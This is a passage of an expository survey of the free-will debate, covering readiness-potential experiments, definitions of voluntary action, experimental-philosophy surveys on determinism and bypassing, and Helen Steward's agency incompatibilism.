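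Other results suggest that the signal involves more than accumulated noise. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, let people skip a wait for a visual stimulus whenever they chose. As the movement approached, brain activity varied less from one skip to the next, and the noise model could reproduce this only with the added assumption that the noise itself decreases. Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, had 36 people press a button whose effects were more or less predictable, and linked the signal to the effects the participants expected. Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about what the readiness potential is, but few current explanations treat its onset as the moment of an unconscious decision.

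### Choices that matter

Pressing a button for no reason is also an odd example of free will, since people usually care about free will in connection with decisions like Maria's. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared decisions that had consequences with arbitrary ones. They showed 18 participants pairs of charities that the participants had rated beforehand. In some blocks, participants chose which charity would receive $1,000. In others, each charity received $500 whichever key the participants pressed. Participants had to respond as soon as they decided.

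| | Choice decides who gets $1,000 | Each charity gets $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 2.33 seconds | 0.99 seconds |
| Consistency with earlier ratings (chance is 0.5) | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Participants whose signal fell significantly in the last second (the readiness potential is a fall in voltage) | 5 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices. Maoz and colleagues call it "strikingly absent" before the donation choices, which is slightly too strong because their main analysis was inconclusive about whether a small signal was present. When they used a baseline closer to the movement, the data were about three times as likely if there was no signal as if there was one. The difference between the two kinds of choice is still clear, and it persisted when they compared the faster participants' donation choices with the slower participants' arbitrary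 ones.

The result is a good reason not to apply Libet's findings to Maria. It does not show that important decisions begin consciously, because participants did not report when they decided and other unconscious activity could have come first. It is also unclear whether having a reason makes the signal disappear. The people who skipped the wait in Khalighinejad and colleagues' experiment did so to save time and still showed a readiness potential, possibly because they had no reason to skip at one moment rather than the next.

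### From an early signal to no free will

Applied to Priya, the argument against free will runs as follows:

1. The readiness potential begins before Priya is conscious of deciding to press the button.
2. The readiness potential is the beginning of her decision.
3. So her decision begins unconsciously.
4. A free decision must begin in consciousness.
5. So Priya does not decide freely.

Schurger's model gives us a reason to doubt step 2. But even if step 2 is true, none of the argument's steps involves determinism or provides evidence for it. A signal can come before a decision without guaranteeing it, and even Fried's predictions were wrong in up to a fifth of cases. Libet's method could not show that the signal guarantees a movement, because he averaged only recordings that ended in one. To show that, we would also have to check whether a movement followed every similar build-up.

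A perfect predictor would not settle whether determinism is true either. It might show that brain activity fixes Priya's decision a second in advance, but determinism implies that the distant past and the laws of nature fix it too, and something undetermined could have happened two seconds before she pressed. If her conscious urge had come before any measurable signal, determinism could still be true, because earlier events could have determined the urge. Schurger's model does not support indeterminism, because its noise describes fluctuations that nobody can predict in practice, and a deterministic brain could produce those.

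The argument therefore depends on step 4. *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action* (Shum, Galang and Brass, 2025) calls it a common intuition that if people have free will, brain signals reflecting a decision should occur only after the decision. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (Verschure, 2026) traces the idea to Descartes and rejects the assumption that agency needs a conscious "spark" to start each movement.

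Neither compatibilism nor incompatibilism implies step 4. A compatibilist like Fischer cares whether the mechanism behind Priya's decision is her own and responds to reasons. She would leave the button alone if she smelled smoke, even if her decision to press it would otherwise have begun unconsciously. An event-causal libertarian requires that the past not determine the decision, and an unconscious process could meet that requirement as well as a conscious one. Consciousness may still matter, since Haggard thinks most theorists agree that an action is more strongly voluntary the more aware a person is of her reasons for it. But someone can be aware of her reasons without consciously starting the process that leads to her decision.

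It is also doubtful that Priya's decision begins with the readiness potential, even if that signal starts her movement. *The performance of mind* argues that Libet's participants consciously intended to move before the readiness potential began, because they had already agreed to do so. They had only the exact moment left to settle. Any reasons Priya has in the experiment are reasons for taking part and following the instructions, and she considered those consciously before she sat down.

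### What counts as a voluntary action

Priya's press counts as voluntary in these experiments because of how researchers define the term. According to *Action fluency and conscious intention* (August 2026), the lack of an agreed definition has limited progress. The paper describes Haggard's proposed cluster of features: the person is conscious of the action, the action is spontaneous or innovative, no external event immediately triggers it, and it has a goal or responds to reasons. Most studies focus on only one of these features.

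The features can conflict. Asking Priya to move whenever she feels like it makes her movement more spontaneous but removes any reason for its timing. Some critics also suspect that participants do what they think the experimenter regards as voluntary.

The table gives two readings of three common experimental terms.

| Term | Reading both sides could accept | Reading that requires indeterminism |
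|---|---|---|
| Internally generated | No single outside event tells Priya when or how to move. | Nothing outside Priya, past or present, was sufficient for her movement. |
| Spontaneous | She did not plan the moment and has no particular reason for it. | No earlier state of the world fixed the moment. |
| Free choice between equivalent buttons | Nobody tells her which to press, and she does not know in advance which she will press. | She could have pressed the other with the same past and laws of nature. |

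Compatibilists can accept all three definitions on the first reading, and so can incompatibilists, provided that "free" means only "uninstructed". Haggard clearly intends something like the first reading of "internally generated". He says that such an action does not come out of nothing, and gives the example of a vote, which depends on a candidate's record, the party's manifesto and even the order of names on the ballot paper. The vote is voluntary because the voter combines so much information that no single stimulus triggers it. Doubling up from a sudden stomach pain has an internal cause but is hardly voluntary.

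Haggard also considers the ability to do otherwise. He thinks behavioural scientists have difficulty with this criterion because they start from what a person actually did. In his version, a voluntary action would occur in some possible situations and not in others. A determinist can accept that, since the situations may have different pasts. Van Inwagen could accept it as a description of behaviour but would deny that it captures what "able" means.

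According to *Circular causality in volition* (Liljenström, 2025), free will is commonly defined as the capacity to make choices "not strictly determined by prior causes". A compatibilist has to reject this definition. No recording of the readiness potential could verify that Priya's choice meets it either, because nobody can rewind her world and see whether she presses the button at a different moment.

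*Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness* describes voluntary actions as self-initiated and performed without immediate external incentives, such as rewards or threats. This description is neutral about determinism but would be too narrow as a general definition, because someone who leaves a burning building or takes a job for the pay is also acting voluntarily.

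How much a choice between equivalent options shows about free will also depends on the theory of free will. In *When Is the Will Free?* (1989), van Inwagen argued that people can do otherwise only in a few kinds of situation, such as choosing between options they have no reason to rank. Pressing one of two identical buttons is therefore a central case of freedom for him. A compatibilist who values responsiveness to reasons will learn more from the donation experiment, where choices followed the participants' own ratings.

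### Whether the brain has a deciding stage

All these experiments assume that a decision comes between perceiving and acting. Tom James, a cognitive neuroscientist at Indiana University, rejects that picture in *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (2025), which the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* published in 2026. He criticizes four assumptions that researchers make about the simple decisions they study:

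- The brain works in separate stages of sensing, thinking and acting.
- Each stage causes the next in a fixed sequence.
- The process relies on internal representations of the world.
- The decisions are volitional, meaning that thinking causes the action and the person is in control.

James gives the example of a diner who orders by pointing at a menu. She seems to read, think and then point, but she also makes dozens of eye movements while reading and adjusts her posture to keep her balance while pointing. Each of these additional movements selects one option from many, although she does not deliberate about them. James thinks that explaining deliberate actions with a central controller puts a little person inside the brain, whose own decisions would then need explaining. He prefers to explain all action by feedback loops that continually adjust what an organism senses.

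He does not deny that people make decisions, but he thinks neural mechanisms cause both decisions and actions, and therefore that decisions do not cause actions. Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain* reports his comparison with a university that "took certain actions" during a protest. The phrase is convenient, but a detailed explanation would mention meetings between officials and a call to the police.

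The comparison supports only part of his view. If officials called the police on the university's behalf, the university did call them, and its action had effects. Similarly, a decision could consist of neural processes spread across sensory and motor areas and still cause a movement. James rules this out by treating decisions as nonphysical, but a physicalist who accepts the causal theory of action can say that each decision is a physical process described in less detail. His evidence counts against a separate deciding stage, but the causal theory can be true without one.

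James's objection also has nothing to do with determinism. If decisions never caused actions, compatibilists and event-causal libertarians would both have to give up their accounts of control. But he excludes tasks that involve long periods of reasoning, so his criticism applies more directly to Priya than to Maria.

### Measuring agency over decisions

*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) treats deciding as a mental action that researchers should measure in its own right. Kong distinguishes three levels of the sense of agency, which is the experience of controlling one's actions and their effects. When Priya turns on a lamp, she may feel that she made the room brighter (outcome), that she moved her finger (action) and that she made up her mind to do it (decision). She can have the last feeling without moving, for example if she decides to leave the lamp off.

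Existing measures of agency mostly depend on movement. One of the most common uses the finding that people judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect to be shorter than an interval between two events in which they did not act. Coercion can weaken this shortening even when people move normally, so the measure may detect something about how they came to act. But expecting the effect, or believing that one event caused the other, can also shorten the judged interval, and the results often do not match what people say about their sense of control. Kong proposes experiments that would focus on decisions.

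The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. James accepts that actions *feel* as if decisions cause them, and Kong wants to measure a feeling. He could therefore accept her measurements while denying that the brain has a deciding stage. But he would disagree with her further claim that the brain selects, commits to and withholds intentions before it produces movement.

Measuring the feeling of having decided would not require a position on free will, since people can report that they made up their own minds whether or not determinism is true. For the same reason, the measurement would not show who controls a decision. Professor Plum would presumably report a strong sense of having decided in all four of Pereboom's cases, even the first. Someone might also decide for good reasons with little feeling of having decided. Researchers would also need to check whether a decision changes when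 a person's reasons change, as the choices between charities did.

Verschure hopes to measure free will itself, which he analyses as six capacities that come in degrees: simulating situations independently of immediate input, having drives of one's own, generating alternatives, governing oneself by norms, sticking to intentions over time, and recognizing one's actions as one's own. A companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, proposes a test that would disturb the mechanisms behind these capacities instead of relying on outward performance.

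He claims that his analysis dissolves the conflict between determinism and libertarian freedom. But he uses "leeway" to mean the capacity to generate alternatives, and says the process that generates them must be deterministic. A libertarian could agree that Priya is good at thinking of alternatives and still deny that, given the same past and laws of nature, she could have chosen a different one.

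## What people think happens to the mind in a determined world

Psychologists can define "decision" to suit their experiments, but many philosophers want a definition that fits what people ordinarily mean by the word. Experimental philosophers study ordinary meanings with surveys. In one common design, people read about a deterministic universe and then say whether anyone there could have free will and whether people's beliefs and desires there affect what they do. Many answer that beliefs and desires there have no effect on what people do. Compatibilists and incompatibilists agree that determinism does not imply this, so researchers have tried to work out why people say it.

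### Universe A

Many of these surveys use a description of two universes that Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe published in 2007. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries at lunch. Given the past, John had to decide as he did. In Universe B, earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. Mary also decides to have fries there, but she could have decided differently given the same past.

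Only 14 per cent of participants said that a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible. When a separate group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house to kill his wife and children, 72 per cent held him fully responsible. *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* (Nahmias, 2006) summarizes other early surveys, in which between two thirds and four fifths of participants said that people in deterministic stories acted freely and responsibly. Nahmias suspected that people worry about bypassing, the idea that their conscious thinking makes no difference to what they do, rather than about determinism itself.

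Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, tested this suspicion on about 250 people. Each person read one of four stories. Two were Nichols and Knobe's, and two described Universe C, which repeatedly restarts from the same conditions and unfolds identically each time. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about free will, responsibility and blame, and with four about bypassing, such as that people's decisions have "no effect" on their actions. Björnsson, in *Incompatibilism and "Bypassed" Agency*, reports a correlation of −0.73 between the two sets of ratings, so people who agreed more with the bypassing statements tended to attribute less freedom and responsibility.

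Murray and Nahmias concluded that many apparently incompatibilist answers come from mistakenly thinking that, if determinism is true, John's wants and decisions have no effect on what he eats for lunch. If they really had no effect, compatibilists would also deny that he chose his lunch freely.

In a second study, they told participants explicitly that mental states in the deterministic Universe A are among the causes of action. This should have corrected a simple misreading, but bypassing answers about Universe A fell only from 66 to 49 per cent, as Rose and Nichols point out in *The Lesson of Bypassing*.

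### Which judgement comes first

Rose and Nichols also object that a correlation does not reveal which judgement causes the other. Wet roads are good evidence of rain, but they do not cause it. When Murray and Nahmias reran their analysis in the opposite direction, their data fitted that too. There are therefore two explanations to compare:

- The story makes people infer bypassing, and they deny free will as a result.
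- The story makes people deny free will, and they agree with the bypassing statements as a result.

Rose and Nichols asked 60 people about either Universe A or Universe B and used a computer search to find the causal model that best fitted the answers. The resulting model matched the second explanation, and the first did not fit. But the sample was small, and the search was limited to causes the survey had measured.

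They suggest that many people think decisions are inherently undetermined, and therefore that nobody in Universe A decides anything. People who agree that decisions have no effect there would then mean that no decisions are made. Similarly, random processes do not affect behaviour in a deterministic world, because it contains none.

Their second experiment compared decisions with arithmetic and with a physical event. Of the 158 participants, 95 passed the comprehension checks, and the table gives their results.

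| Event in a deterministic universe | Possible cause | Average agreement that the cause has no effect (1 to 7) | Participants who said such events happen there |
|---|---|---|---|
| People make decisions | What they think and want | 4.75 | 53% |
| People add numbers | The numbers | 3.50 | 88% |
| Trees fall over | The earth's shaking | 2.00 | 100% |

People who denied that anyone makes decisions were also more likely to agree with the bypassing statement. But the arithmetic question was not a close match for the decision question, because it was about whether the numbers matter rather than whether anyone's thoughts do.

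A third experiment, with 103 people, used more closely matched stories. John looks at a menu and orders fries, and Mark looks at the prices and tells a friend that fries and a soda cost $6. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants agreed more strongly that Mark had added the prices (4.69) than that John had made a decision (4.07). The difference is real but modest, and on average participants still agreed that John had made a decision. These experiments give little support to Leo's claim to Nora that nobody reasons in a deterministic world, at least when the reasoning is arithmetic.

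### No effect, or no independent effect

Björnsson rejects both explanations. He thinks participants who say that John's wants have "no effect" may mean that the wants have no *independent* effect. An employee might likewise say that a manager who only passes on orders from head office has no effect, while knowing that the orders go through her. If participants mean that John's wants only transmit what earlier events had already settled, they have not misunderstood determinism.

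To test this, Björnsson added a statement that earlier events typically cause an action by affecting what the person believes and wants. Anyone who thinks that beliefs and wants don't cause actions should reject it. But 122 of 155 participants agreed at least slightly, and those who agreed more with the bypassing statements were slightly more likely to accept it. In another experiment, with 109 people, the two answers were unrelated. Many people therefore seem to think both that causes work through John's wants and that his wants have no effect. These views are consistent only if "no effect" has a weaker meaning than Murray and Nahmias intended.

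The second experiment also counts against Rose and Nichols's suggestion. Björnsson asked participants whether people in the universe have beliefs about their situation and make decisions based on them. Causal models in which participants first deny this and then infer bypassing did not fit the answers. But he agrees with Rose and Nichols that beliefs about bypassing do not explain why participants deny responsibility.

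Björnsson proposes that we hold someone responsible when we see her motives as an important part of the explanation of what happened. What seems important depends on one's point of view. A householder may say that a house burned down because lightning struck it, while a fire engineer may say that it burned down because it had no lightning rod. The description of Universe A leads readers to trace everything back to the beginning of the universe, which makes John's wants seem like a minor part of the explanation. Bill's motives are vivid enough that readers again see them as the explanation. This would account for the difference between the 14 and 72 per cent, but Björnsson did not directly measure which explanation his participants had in mind.

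### Bypassing, fatalism and intrusion

People can also misunderstand determinism in ways that make them attribute *more* freedom. Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, looked for three errors:

- *Bypassing.* John's beliefs and wants make no difference to what he does.
- *Fatalism.* John will have fries no matter what he tries to do, or even if the past had been different.
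- *Intrusion.* John could have decided differently after exactly the same past. This brings indeterminism into a story that excludes it.

They ran two studies with 585 people in total and registered their plans in advance. The first used Universe A. In the second, a supercomputer deduces from the laws of nature and the present state of the world that Jeremy will rob a bank in 45 years. Each participant rated four statements about one kind of error. The table shows the percentage of participants whose average answer indicated that error.

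| Error | Universe A | Supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | 91% | 43% |
| Fatalism | 90% | 67% |
| Intrusion | 57% | 71% |

Half of the participants said that people in Universe A could have free will, and 76 per cent said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. In both studies, people who made the intrusion error more strongly also attributed more free will, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.61. Neither compatibilists nor incompatibilists can safely count these answers as support, because some apparent compatibilists may be imagining that Jeremy's decision is undetermined, and some apparent incompatibilists may be imagining that his mind has no effect on what he does.

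The error rates are probably too high, however, because philosophers who understand determinism could agree with some of the statements.

| Statement about Universe A | Error it is supposed to reveal | Who could agree without making that error |
|---|---|---|
| What people want and believe does not affect what they do. | Bypassing | Anyone who means "no independent effect" |
| It is not up to John whether he eats fries. | Bypassing | Incompatibilists |
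| John could have decided against fries, although earlier events completely caused his decision. | Intrusion | Compatibilists such as Lewis |
| People could have decided differently after exactly the same events. | Intrusion | Nobody who accepts the story |

If the consequence argument works, Maria's decision is not up to her, but van Inwagen does not think that her reasons therefore have no effect. Samuel Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer answer this objection in *Do People Understand Determinism?* (Dylan Murray, who worked with Nahmias, is a different researcher.) They note that people who say an action is not "up to" the person also tend to say that the person's wants and beliefs have no effect. But if Björnsson is right about what "no effect" means, this correlation does not show that either answer is mistaken.

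Their own study tested 556 people for all three errors, using seven descriptions of determinism. About a third of participants made all three, and fewer than 3 per cent made none. Among people who did not make the intrusion error, those who made the bypassing error attributed much less free will than those who did not, but there was no detectable difference among people who made the intrusion error. Murray and colleagues conclude that people who have not studied philosophy probably lack the concept of determinism.

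In 2024 another team tried to teach the concept with videos showing how a deterministic world changes, and all three errors became significantly less common. Viewers rated free will higher than readers of the Universe A story did, and lower than readers of the supercomputer story did. An analysis linked the first difference to fewer bypassing errors and the second to fewer intrusion errors. The team had also adapted part of the accompanying text to discourage bypassing errors, so the videos may not be the only cause of the improvement. The experiment suggests that people can learn the concept quickly, which is compatible with their not having had it before.

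### Volcanoes, computers and ice cream

People do not make the same mistake about everything in a deterministic universe, so they do not simply misunderstand causation in it. Oisín Deery and colleagues found that people still think a volcanic eruption depends on the physical processes before it. Knobe found that they also think a computer's programs and data affect what it does, and that people's emotions affect their facial expressions.

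Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, adds that people think someone in a deterministic universe could crave ice cream and give in, but not that she could crave it and resist. Together with the result about emotions, this suggests that people think some mental states still affect what happens in such a universe. They seem to see cravings and emotions as ordinary causes, and deciding or resisting as something a person does *to* those causes. On that view, no one could decide or resist in a universe where earlier events settle everything.

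In an earlier survey, Nahmias asked 99 students whether events would repeat themselves if the universe started again with the same conditions and laws. Of these, 42 said yes for a lightning strike, and 36 said yes for a woman's choice of ice cream and another woman's theft of a necklace. Only nine thought that the lightning would repeat but the choices would not. Few students, then, thought that human choices are the only undetermined events. They might still have thought that choices are the only events that *have* to be undetermined, but Nahmias did not ask about that.

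Knobe concludes that people really do hold an extreme form of incompatibilism, in which determinism rules out ordinary human agency as well as moral responsibility. He objects to rewriting the surveys until such answers disappear, because he thinks a survey on a controversial subject should record what people believe, including beliefs the researchers consider badly mistaken.

Samuel Murray replied that the answers contradict one another. A fair number of participants agree that it makes no sense to say the person made his own choice, that he will act as he does no matter what, and that there was a slight chance he could have chosen otherwise with everything exactly the same. Murray doubts that a single view underlies all three answers. Knobe responded that people have conflicting intuitions, much as philosophers do before they spend decades trying to reconcile them. In *Studying Free Will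 and Moral Responsibility Over Zoom*, Thompson describes an interview that fits this suggestion. The participant thought that a murderer in a deterministic universe lacked free will, but still wanted to call him free and hold him accountable.

Murray granted that people can give inconsistent answers about something even when they have a concept of it, and neither he nor Knobe identified evidence that would settle the matter. But Murray and Knobe are partly talking about different concepts. Someone who has no concept of determinism may still have a clear idea of what deciding is, just as someone who knows nothing about nuclear fission can know what heat is. Murray's argument is therefore a reason not to infer people's idea of deciding from their answers about Universe A, but it does not show that they have no such idea.

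Researchers could instead ask people about agency without describing determinism, as Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle did in 2010. Murray and colleagues report that people's explanations of free will did not mention indeterminism. This is some evidence against Knobe's interpretation, though people may not mention an assumption they have never had to question.

### Determined or powerless

The surveys show that people easily confuse two threats to the mind. One is that the past and the laws of nature determine mental events, and the other is that mental events have no effects. Either could be true without the other, as John's lunch illustrates.

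| | John's decision helps cause his order | John's decision has no effects |
|---|---|---|
| The past and the laws determine his decision | Universe A as its inventors intended it | Universe A with bypassing |
| The past and the laws do not determine his decision | The world as event-causal libertarians see it | A world with undetermined but idle decisions |

The philosophers Sara Bernstein and Jessica Wilson have argued that the problems of free will and mental causation are both forms of a more general problem, which is how a mental event can have effects because of the kind of mental event it is. Even so, a solution to one need not solve the other. Adding chance to John's decision would not give it any effects, and proving that it has effects would not answer the consequence argument. Tom James's claim that decisions do not cause actions is about mental causation.

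An experiment by Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran in 2007 came close to separating the two threats. All the participants read about determined actions, which were explained in either psychological or neurological terms. Björnsson reports that people were quite willing to attribute responsibility after the psychological description and more reluctant after the neurological one. Since both descriptions were deterministic, determinism alone cannot explain the difference. One explanation is that describing actions in terms of neurons makes beliefs and wants seem irrelevant.

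### Whose word is "deciding"?

Some definitions appeal to what "we" call deciding or choosing. This is risky because Rose and Nichols's participants split about evenly on whether people in a deterministic universe make decisions. A philosopher who claims to speak for ordinary usage has to explain why only one half's answers count.

People's views about their own world also vary. More than 90 per cent of Nichols and Knobe's participants thought our universe is more like Universe B, but only 51 per cent of Nadelhoffer and colleagues' participants did. In a study of students in India, Colombia, Hong Kong and the United States, the figure ranged from 68 to 85 per cent.

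The ordinary concept might even depend on what kind of world we live in. Andrew Latham's book *Indirect Freedom*, as summarized on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, proposes that free will requires indeterminism or special libertarian powers if these actually exist, but not if they don't. If "deciding" worked the same way, we would have to know whether our world contains such things before we could say whether John decides anything in Universe A. A definition that copied this feature would therefore not be neutral.

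It is safer to describe the process before naming it. In Björnsson's first experiment, 79 per cent of participants agreed, at least slightly, that earlier events in a deterministic universe cause actions by affecting what people believe and want. A psychologist can define deciding as a process in which beliefs and wants lead someone to settle on what to do. Most people would probably recognize this process in Universe A, though some would refuse to call it deciding. The psychologist can still use the word if she presents the definition as her own and does not cite ordinary usage as proof that determined people decide.

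## Whether a hunting spider is an agent

Some people in these surveys refused to say that anyone in a deterministic universe decides anything. Helen Steward, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, goes further in her 2012 book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* and argues that no person or animal in such a universe would do anything at all. She calls this view "agency incompatibilism".

One of Steward's examples is Portia, a jumping spider that often takes a detour to reach its prey. Suppose a Portia on a perch can see prey at the end of one of two walkways. It has to climb down to reach either walkway and loses sight of the prey on the way, but it still takes the walkway that leads to the prey. Steward thinks the simplest explanation of Portia's hunting treats the spider as an agent, as Reid explains in *A Metaphysics For Freedom by Helen Steward*. On this view, the future was open until the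 spider settled it by acting.

Steward also counts deciding as an action. If she is right, nothing in a deterministic world could meet a correct definition of deciding, so compatibilists could not accept one.

### To act is to settle something

Eagle, in *AJP Book Note*, quotes the argument that Steward's book defends. In slightly simpler words, it runs as follows:

1. If determinism is true, the future is not open.
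2. If there are animals that move themselves, the future is open.
3. There are animals that move themselves.
4. Therefore, determinism is false.

Steward supports step 2 with the idea of settling. When an animal acts, she says, some question is up to it, such as whether, when or how it will move a leg. The animal settles that question by acting, and it can do so only if nothing has settled the question already. Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, suggests a more exact version. An action at a certain time settles whether something is the case if and only if it meets two conditions:

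- Given the laws of nature, the action is sufficient for the thing to be the case, or sufficient for it not to be.
- Given the laws of nature, nothing earlier was sufficient for either.

Suppose Portia steps onto the left walkway at noon. The step meets the first condition because it is sufficient for the spider to be on that walkway. But if determinism is true, the state of the world a century earlier was also sufficient, so the step fails the second condition. The spider has settled nothing, so according to Steward it has not acted.

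This reasoning resembles the consequence argument, but its conclusion is much stronger. Pereboom accepts that Professor Plum makes a decision even though earlier causes determine it, whereas Steward has to say that Plum makes no decision.

### The whole animal as a cause

In Steward's view, the spider itself moves its legs, and no event or state inside the spider can take over this role. She doesn't think that this alone conflicts with determinism, because stones and masses of water are causes too. Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, describes agent causation as the influence of a whole animal on its own parts, and she doesn't believe in a soul that pushes neurons around. An animal can affect its neurons much as a driver moves the clutch plates by pressing the pedal, even if she has never heard of the plates.

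She argues that we need to refer to the whole animal to explain a coincidence in its brain. When an animal dances, neurons in different regions fire in the right combinations at the right times. The earlier states of those neurons don't explain why their firing is so well coordinated. Adding that the animal is trying to dance makes this less mysterious. Coordinating the neurons is part of what trying is, so the trying is not an earlier event that triggers them.

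Buckareff (2013), in a review also titled *A Metaphysics for Freedom*, calls the underlying picture of higher and lower levels quite controversial. Even if we accept it, the coincidence does not require indeterminism, since evolution and learning could have produced a deterministic nervous system whose parts work together. Steward adds indeterminism because the animal's contribution would otherwise seem to come from whatever earlier events made its trying inevitable. This is similar to Pereboom's worry about Plum, but it applies to action itself and not only to responsibility.

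### Two-way powers

Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, describes the ability to act as a "two-way power", which an agent can either exercise or not exercise at a given moment, with all prior conditions held fixed. Water has only a one-way power to dissolve copper sulphate, because under the right conditions it must do so. If Portia has a two-way power to step onto the walkway, then at noon it could have stayed where it was, given exactly the same past.

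Kim Frost has questioned whether there can be two-way powers. Frost argues that a supposedly two-way power is really a one-way power if we can give one description of what it is a power to do, and just a pair of one-way powers if we cannot. Steward answers that "two-way" refers to the ways things might go, not to two ways of exercising the power. Portia exercises its power only by stepping, but it might not have exercised it.

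She also argues that agents must have two-way powers. Someone may have both the power to stand up at noon and the power to sit down at noon. If these were one-way powers, and all the conditions for exercising them were met, the person would have to do both at once, which is impossible. But a compatibilist can reply that the conditions are never all met together, because one power requires wanting to stand and the other wanting to sit. Aristotle gave a similar answer about medicine, which a doctor can use to heal or to harm. According to the *Introduction* (2026) to a special issue on two-way powers, he held that desire or choice determines which the doctor does.

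The same introduction reports that Frost and Maria Alvarez have explored compatibilist accounts of two-way powers, while Steward, E. J. Lowe and Thomas Pink argue for incompatibilist ones. The term "two-way power" is therefore as ambiguous as "open", and a definition of agency that uses it is neutral between compatibilism and incompatibilism only if it doesn't also require the past to be held fixed.

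Steward's version has to distinguish Portia's step from a chance event. She once thought that radium had a two-way power to emit or not emit a particle at a given moment, but she has withdrawn this. She now says that water has the power to dissolve salt at noon because it would certainly do so if someone added salt then. Nothing could make radium emit a particle at noon in particular, so it has no power to do so then, even if it happens to emit one.

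This contrast creates a difficulty for Steward because no conditions guarantee that Portia will exercise a two-way power either, so the test that water passes cannot show that the spider has one. She could say that the spider's step, unlike the radium's emission, depends on what the spider perceives and wants. But this difference would remain even if what the spider perceived and wanted determined its step. Stockdale (2024) says in *Agency incompatibilism, luck, and intelligibility* that Steward accepts that luck is a problem for libertarians and tries to solve it with her theory, including its two-way powers.

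### Settling what was already settled

Clarke grants that "settle" can mean what Steward says it means, but he doubts that our concept of agency contains this meaning. Suppose he wonders whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy. He reads about the case, talks to knowledgeable people and makes up his mind. In doing so, he settles at that moment whether he believes that Oswald acted alone. This is an ordinary use of the word, and it does not seem to imply that his belief was undetermined.

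If determinism is true, there have always been conditions sufficient for Clarke to form that belief when he did, so in one sense the matter was settled long ago. But he had not made up his mind before noon, so in another sense he could still settle it then. The same could be true of Portia, if the past had fixed its route but the spider had not yet selected one.

Steward had tried to prevent this reply with an example about dominoes. The fall of the third domino may settle whether the fourth falls, even if the fourth's fall was inevitable once the first fell. She answered that the third domino doesn't settle the matter *at the time* it falls, because it was already settled. The Oswald example shows, as Steward concedes, that mentioning the time doesn't help, since "settle at a time" has the same two meanings.

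The phrase "up to" is just as flexible. When Clarke and his wife go for a walk, they agree that the route is up to her, though he remains free not to follow it. When he tells a graduate student that a choice of courses is up to her, he may mean only that the handbook neither requires nor forbids it. Neither remark seems to commit him to indeterminism.

Clarke also objects that Steward defends her view mainly by attacking the causal theory of action. Determinism doesn't specify what actions or causes are, so someone could reject the causal theory, agree that whole animals cause their own movements, and still be a compatibilist. Karin Boxer takes a position of this kind in *Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism* (2013). She accepts Steward's case against the causal theory and against the idea that only parts affect wholes, but not Steward's case against determinism. Steward admits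 that she paid too little attention to such views.

Her main defence against Clarke is empirical. She thinks that as children learn to understand animals, they normally develop a concept of an agent with roughly four features:

- It can move its body, or parts of it.
- It has some form of subjective point of view.
- It has at least simple mental states, such as wanting and perceiving.
- It settles some of its own movements, which are therefore not just the inevitable result of what went before.

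Only the last feature conflicts with determinism. Steward supports it with findings from developmental psychology and intuitions philosophers often express, though she does not consider this evidence conclusive. Knobe's interpretation of the Universe A surveys would help her, since he thinks people regard determinism as ruling out ordinary agency. But it is hard to see how studies of young children could establish this feature. A child may expect a spider, but not a ball, to start moving without a push. This shows that the child distinguishes things that need an outside push from things that do not, but the spider's past may still have made its movement inevitable.

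### A compatibilist account of settling

Compatibilists can also give an account of settling. Roughly, an agent settles a matter when its own processes bring about one outcome, and would have brought about another if it had perceived or wanted something different. Clancy (2013) argues in *A Strong Compatibilist Account of Settling* that such an account need not depend on the causal theory of action.

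Steward (2013), in *Responses*, objects that Clancy defines even "unsettled" in terms of agents' mental states, although the decay of an atom can be unsettled without any agent being involved. She then improves the account on the compatibilist's behalf. In her version, an agent settles a matter at a certain time if and only if:

- the outcome depends on the agent's mental states at that time;
- it does not depend on anyone's mental states later; and
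- nothing about it remains open afterwards.

Portia can meet these conditions in a deterministic world if it has simple mental states. If it had remembered the prey as being at the end of the right walkway, it would have gone right.

Steward still thinks this leaves out the agent. In an example of Clancy's, Rufus boards a bus because he wants to save money on petrol, and his attitudes and other internal conditions determine that he will. Steward sees no role left for Rufus, because his properties, rather than Rufus himself, settle whether he boards. A compatibilist can answer as Levy did about Ruth's beliefs. Rufus's attitudes are part of what he is, so when they cause his boarding, he causes it. Steward accepts that an animal can be a cause even though its neurons carry out everything it does. She would need to explain why an animal's wants would prevent it from being the cause when its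 neurons do not. She answers that nothing can make an action inevitable, but she recognizes that this returns us to the original dispute.

### Who and what would count as an agent

Another objection is that Steward's concept does not pick out the right things. Eagle thinks that if physicists discovered that deterministic laws govern every particle in animals' bodies, we would still call people and other animals agents. So what we have been calling agency is probably compatible with determinism.

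Steward could reply that we would be making a mistake. Eagle answers that before people accepted evolution, their idea of a well-adapted animal included a designer. When they found that no designer was needed, they didn't conclude that no animal had ever been well adapted. Similarly, even if our concept of agency includes indeterminism, the things we apply it to may not involve any. This weakens step 3 of Steward's argument, because we can see that Portia moves itself in an everyday sense, but not that it does so in a sense that requires an open future.

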